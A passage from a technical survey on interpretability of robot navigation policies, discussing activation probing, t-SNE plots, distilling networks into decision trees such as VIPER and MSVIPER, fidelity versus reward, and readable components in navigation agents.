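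The drone also learned to point its camera at the gates, although no reward directly encouraged this. The policy in *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) learned the same behaviour. It flew a real drone at up to 9 metres per second, but it received computer-rendered images during the flight, so the experiment did not test the policy on real camera images.

### Previous actions and a plot of a microrobot's policy

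Researchers have also examined networks that control walking, a narrower task than navigation. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) measured how many independent directions of input change a legged robot's network responds to. How this number varied over a stride was associated with how smoothly the robot moved, both in simulation and on hardware. *SleepWalking* (2026) applied linear probes to a humanoid's policy that takes no camera input. The layer just before the output retained the previous action more strongly than any other individual signal, and the probe explained 97% of that action's variation.

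A trace of the previous action can make a network appear to encode more about its surroundings than it does. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, trained a PPO policy to steer magnetic microrobots, including a coated pollen grain about 20 micrometres wide, through channels shaped like blood vessels. Software converts overhead camera images into 36 points on the surrounding walls. Training in simulation took less than ten minutes, and the policy worked on real microrobots without further training.

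To see what the policy had learned, Sun and colleagues plotted the activations of its last hidden layer using t-SNE, which tends to place points with similar activations close together. They coloured each point by which of four directions the policy chose, and points of the same colour formed clear groups. They describe this as consistent with the layer encoding the direction of the goal and the shape of the nearby walls.

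The plot would probably look much the same if the layer encoded neither. The layer has 16 units, and the policy's output is simply a weighted sum of their activations, a = w · h + b. For any two situations,

|a − a′| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h − h′‖,

so if two points have nearly identical activations, their actions must be nearly identical too. Some grouping by action follows from this, whatever the activations represent. Even a network with random weights would tend to show it if one split its range of outputs into four colours.

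The policy also receives its previous action as an input, and its reward penalises abrupt changes of direction. A network that mostly repeated its last action would produce similar groups without any information about walls or goals. A better test would compare the network's activations only across situations in which the policy chose the same action, and check whether they still differ with the position of the walls or the goal. Running the same test on an untrained network would provide the baseline.

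The output is an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. These two limits are the same direction, and one of the four colours in the plot covers both ends of the range. Whether the points of that colour form one group or two could be more revealing than the overall grouping. If they form one, the layer may represent directions. If they form two, it may only be preparing the output number. The real microrobot occasionally turned a full circle on the spot, which the researchers attribute to the jump between −180 and 180 degrees.

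## Replacing the network with a policy people can read

Engineers can try to run the robot with a policy that people can read, instead of interpreting a trained network. Some groups train a network and then fit a readable copy, such as a decision tree, to its behaviour. Others design the agent so that some of its internal quantities, such as the distance to the goal, have a fixed meaning, and let training determine the rest. A copy can make the whole decision rule readable, but usually only when its inputs are already meaningful numbers. Designing the agent this way works with camera images, but much of the agent stays opaque.

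### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is there less than 0.5 metres of free space ahead?" A simple way to copy a network is to record the situations it encounters and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to these pairs. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to situations the network never got into, such as being wedged against a wall, so the recorded pairs include no examples of what to do there.

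Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this problem with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the trained network and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit another tree to the whole collection, and go back to step 3.
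5. After a set number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

An older imitation method, DAgger, already worked roughly like this. VIPER also draws its training examples in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

the reward the network would lose by taking the worst action in state s. If the worst action costs 0.1 in an open room and 5 beside a staircase, states beside the staircase get 50 times the weight. The tree then uses more of its questions where mistakes are expensive. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

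PPO does not learn Q, so for networks trained with it, Bastani and colleagues use the log-probability of each action instead. The weight then measures how much more probable the network makes its most likely action than its least likely one, which may differ from how much a wrong action matters. In the nine-weight toy policy, the gap between the best and worst scores is 2.4 in the original scene but only 0.24 in the scene ten times smaller. VIPER would give the smaller scene a tenth of the weight, although a wrong move matters more in the tighter space.

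### When a tree is readable

The Pong network received images, but the tree received a few numbers extracted from them, such as the position and velocity of the ball. A tree could in principle test pixels directly, but a test such as "is pixel 4,012 brighter than 0.3?" means something different every time a robot's camera moves.

*MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to robot navigation, with numerical inputs and a fixed list of actions. This version collects examples from several simulated environments of increasing difficulty. The table shows the average reward per step, with the number of nodes in brackets.

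| Task | Network | VIPER tree | MSVIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.29 | 0.23 (2,651) | 0.30 (411) |
| Find and follow a person in a warehouse | 0.464 | 0.097 (2,073) | 0.19 (1,681) |

The smaller tree matched the network at avoiding obstacles but lost more than half the reward in the warehouse. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that such copies perform poorly when a tree is a bad approximation of the original policy.

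The toy policy goes forward if the centre reading exceeds a third of the larger side reading. An ordinary decision tree can only approximate even this simple rule, because it compares one reading at a time with a fixed number. It has to fit the rule's sloping boundary with a staircase, and each gain in accuracy takes more nodes. An "oblique" tree can compare weighted sums of readings, so it reproduces the policy exactly with three kinds of test: whether three times the centre reading exceeds the left one, whether it exceeds the right one, and which side reading is larger.

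Where a decision tree can replace the network, engineers can repair it without retraining. Roth and colleagues repaired a tree of 319 nodes that made the robot freeze in every trial. They searched for endpoints where the action was "stop" although the obstacles were stationary, and replaced that action with a turn. They could search this way because the tree's inputs included an occupancy grid, so each endpoint corresponded to an arrangement of obstacles that could be described. Changing 12 nodes reduced freezing to 5% of trials. With another tree, the robot swung needlessly from left to right 96% of the time, and changing 11 of the 1,429 nodes reduced this to 6%.

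Large decision trees are only partly readable. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 questions per agent. A person can trace any one decision, which takes at most 15 questions, but could hardly take in the whole policy.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) separately measure the time a policy takes to compute one action and its length when written out as a plain program. They fitted roughly 40,000 copies of trained networks' policies, in forms including trees, linear formulas and small networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks. On average they fell well short on simulated robots and on Atari games, even though the games supplied lists of objects instead of pixels.

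One of their examples is as short as the toy policy. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to get out, and the formula scores three actions from the car's position x and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, the formula pushes left if the car is moving left at more than about 0.009 per step, and otherwise pushes right. So it pushes the car roughly in the direction it is already moving.

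For larger policies, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes a tree step by step and measures the reward after each cut. Engineers can then see how much performance they would lose in exchange for a tree they can read in full.

### Fidelity to the original policy

Fidelity is the usual measure of how well a copy matches its original. It is the share of tested states in which both choose the same action:

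F = (1/|S|) Σ_s 1[π_copy(s) = π_original(s)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. A fidelity of 95% sounds high, but a navigation episode has many steps. If disagreements were independent, the chance of 50 matching actions in a row would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real disagreements are not independent. They may all occur at one difficult doorway and leave most routes unchanged, or the copy may turn off early and spend the rest of the episode in rooms the original would never have entered.

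Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking copies of a policy by fidelity can put the worse one first. In their example, the original policy goes left along a corridor, turns off just before the end and collects a large reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with the original in every state but one, but it misses the turn and gets no reward. Another copy always goes right and disagrees with the original in almost every state, yet it finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

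Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found a similar mismatch in practice. They copied networks trained on two Atari games and on LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land softly between two flags. The LunarLander copies received named quantities such as height, speed and angle, while the Atari copies received 16 features that a convolutional network computed from the screen. Qian and colleagues used Shapley values to describe how much each feature contributed to the original network's choices, then fitted trees and formulas to the states that the network itself had visited.

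Copies of one LunarLander network, trained with the algorithm DQN, gave these results:

| Copy | Fidelity | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The copy with lower fidelity earned about four times as much reward as the other copy and twice as much as the network. This makes it a better controller, but a poor explanation of why the network performed so badly.

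In Ms. Pac-Man, decision trees matched the reward of two networks almost exactly, but their questions have no obvious meaning. One decision depends on whether feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A language model asked to explain this decision in plain English mostly restated which features were above or below their thresholds. People can follow such a tree correctly without learning anything about ghosts or corridors. Qian and colleagues also print the trees only to a depth of three questions, while the rewards they report come from the full trees.

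### Agents with readable parts

An explicit map is the most familiar readable part of a navigation policy. People can check the map directly, but the network that fills it in from camera images stays opaque.

*AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) collected success rates for agents that follow written directions in unfamiliar buildings. MapNav, which gives a language model an annotated map, succeeds in 39.7% of episodes, and GA-VLN, which uses a bird's-eye representation, in 61.0%. The best agent without depth sensing reaches 73.2%. The systems also differ in model size and training data, so the difference does not measure how much using a map lowers success.

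Mayo and colleagues' object-finding agent combines three maps of attention weights, based on the target, the previous action and the memory. Its success rate was 46.2%, up from 40.9% for the agent they built on, but they had also changed the training algorithm. With the original type of algorithm, the success rate was 43.2%, so attention may account for less than half of the gain. Removing the target map lowered the success rate to 29.6%.

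These weights filter less than they appear to. Each map applies a softmax to similarities between −1 and 1, so its largest weight is at most e², or about 7.4, times its smallest. The agent can sharpen the contrast when it combines the maps, but a low weight only shrinks an area's features, and later layers may still use them. The encoder also stays opaque. In one failure, the agent stopped at a bathtub while looking for a sink, and an attention map cannot show why the network confused the two.

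Milikic and colleagues' video-trained network estimates the distance to the goal and passes that estimate to their policy. People can read the estimate and watch it fall as the goal comes into view, but they still can't read the policy's own image features or its LSTM memory.

| Policy | HM3D buildings | Gibson buildings | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance estimated from images | 58.7% | 76.2% | 22 of 25 trials |
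| Same policy, simulator distance with imitated errors | 90.2% | 92.2% | not applicable |
| End-to-end network | 71.6% | 91.1% | 15 of 25 trials |

The first two rows use the same policy weights, so the difference between them comes from the distance estimate. Because the connection between the two networks is readable, researchers can replace the estimate with a better one and see how much performance improves. The system did worse than an end-to-end network in simulation but better on a real robot. Most of its lead on the robot comes from one of five routes, where it succeeded in all five trials and the end-to-end network in none. On the other four routes combined, it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the end-to-end network in 15.

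AlphaNav's network outputs the direction of the route in 24 bins of 15 degrees, the position of the next waypoint in the image, whether the route is in view, and the probability that it is time to stop. A fixed, hand-written controller uses these outputs to choose each action. It stops if the stop probability is high enough. If the route is visible ahead, it turns towards the waypoint and moves 1 metre. Otherwise, it usually turns in the predicted direction and looks again.

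Karim and colleagues ran the same weights with two controllers. One ignored the predicted direction and turned 90 degrees at a time until the route came into view, and it succeeded in 39.7% of episodes. The one that used the direction succeeded in 53.6%. When they gave the controller correct values for all its inputs, it succeeded in 99.7%, so nearly all failures come from the network's predictions. Correcting only the decision to stop raised success to 72.5%. An end-to-end policy would not allow such a clear diagnosis. But the diagnosis ends at the network's outputs, and why a model with 2 billion parameters stops in the wrong place is still unknown. (AlphaNav learned by imitation, not from reward. As in VIPER, part of its training used correct answers for the states it reached by itself.)

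The humanoid robot in *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026) divides the task similarly. One version of its network predicts a navigation goal, and a separate layer avoids obstacles on the way there. Another version predicts up to four actions at a time, which gives an observer less to check.

*Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) replaces the network that estimates future reward with fuzzy rules. One rule might be "if the goal is near and the way ahead is clear, the value is 2", where "near" applies to a greater or lesser degree. The estimate is an average of the rules' values, weighted by how well each rule applies. These rules affect what the policy learns, but the trained robot does not use them to choose actions.

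Their policy also computes a "behaviour mode" m, meant to describe what the robot is trying to do. A convolutional network condenses the laser scan into features z, another layer computes m from z, and the action depends on both:

m = g(z),  a = π(z, m, robot's own state).

Everything in m is already in z, so the policy could ignore m and still choose the same actions. A person might find m easy to interpret and yet learn nothing about why the robot turned. Changing m while holding z fixed would show whether the policy uses m.

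*ConceptTree* (2026), a system for robot arms, prevents this bypass. Its decision tree receives only a list of named concepts, so anyone can change one concept and recompute the decision. The network that detects the concepts in camera images is still opaque, and the robot cannot act on anything the list leaves out.

### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards?

Some researchers argue that systems whose mistakes could injure people should use readable policies from the start. An explanation of an opaque network may be wrong in situations nobody has tested. The altered Atari scenes showed this for explanations based on saliency maps. With a readable policy, people can inspect the actual rule that controls the robot.

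It is also easier to prove how such a policy will behave. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. The tree played perfectly in ordinary tests, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. After they added one question at the top of the tree, the program proved that the tree could never lose. Each check took under five seconds.

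However, the original network did not make this mistake, so copying had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues say they could not tell whether the network had other faults. The example shows that a copy can be worse than the original, but that its faults are much easier to find and remove.

Readable policies lose performance on harder tasks, which is an argument for explaining capable networks instead of replacing them. A warehouse robot that often loses the person it should follow is not safer just because people can read its rule. Large trees can also be hard to read. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated running robot earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Kohler and colleagues cite the argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. They also found that no type of policy offers the best balance of readability and reward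 on every task, and that simpler policies sometimes earn more.

Whether a readable policy is preferable depends on the task. For obstacle avoidance with numerical inputs, Roth and colleagues' tree matched the network and could be repaired by hand, which is a strong reason to prefer it. For finding an object or a photographed place with a camera, none of these systems has a readable rule that covers every step from pixels to actions. Engineers can make the last part of such an agent readable, and perhaps prove things about it, but the proof assumes that the encoder's output is correct. If the encoder represents a glass door as free space, a robot can drive into the door even if its tree always avoids the obstacles in the encoder's output.
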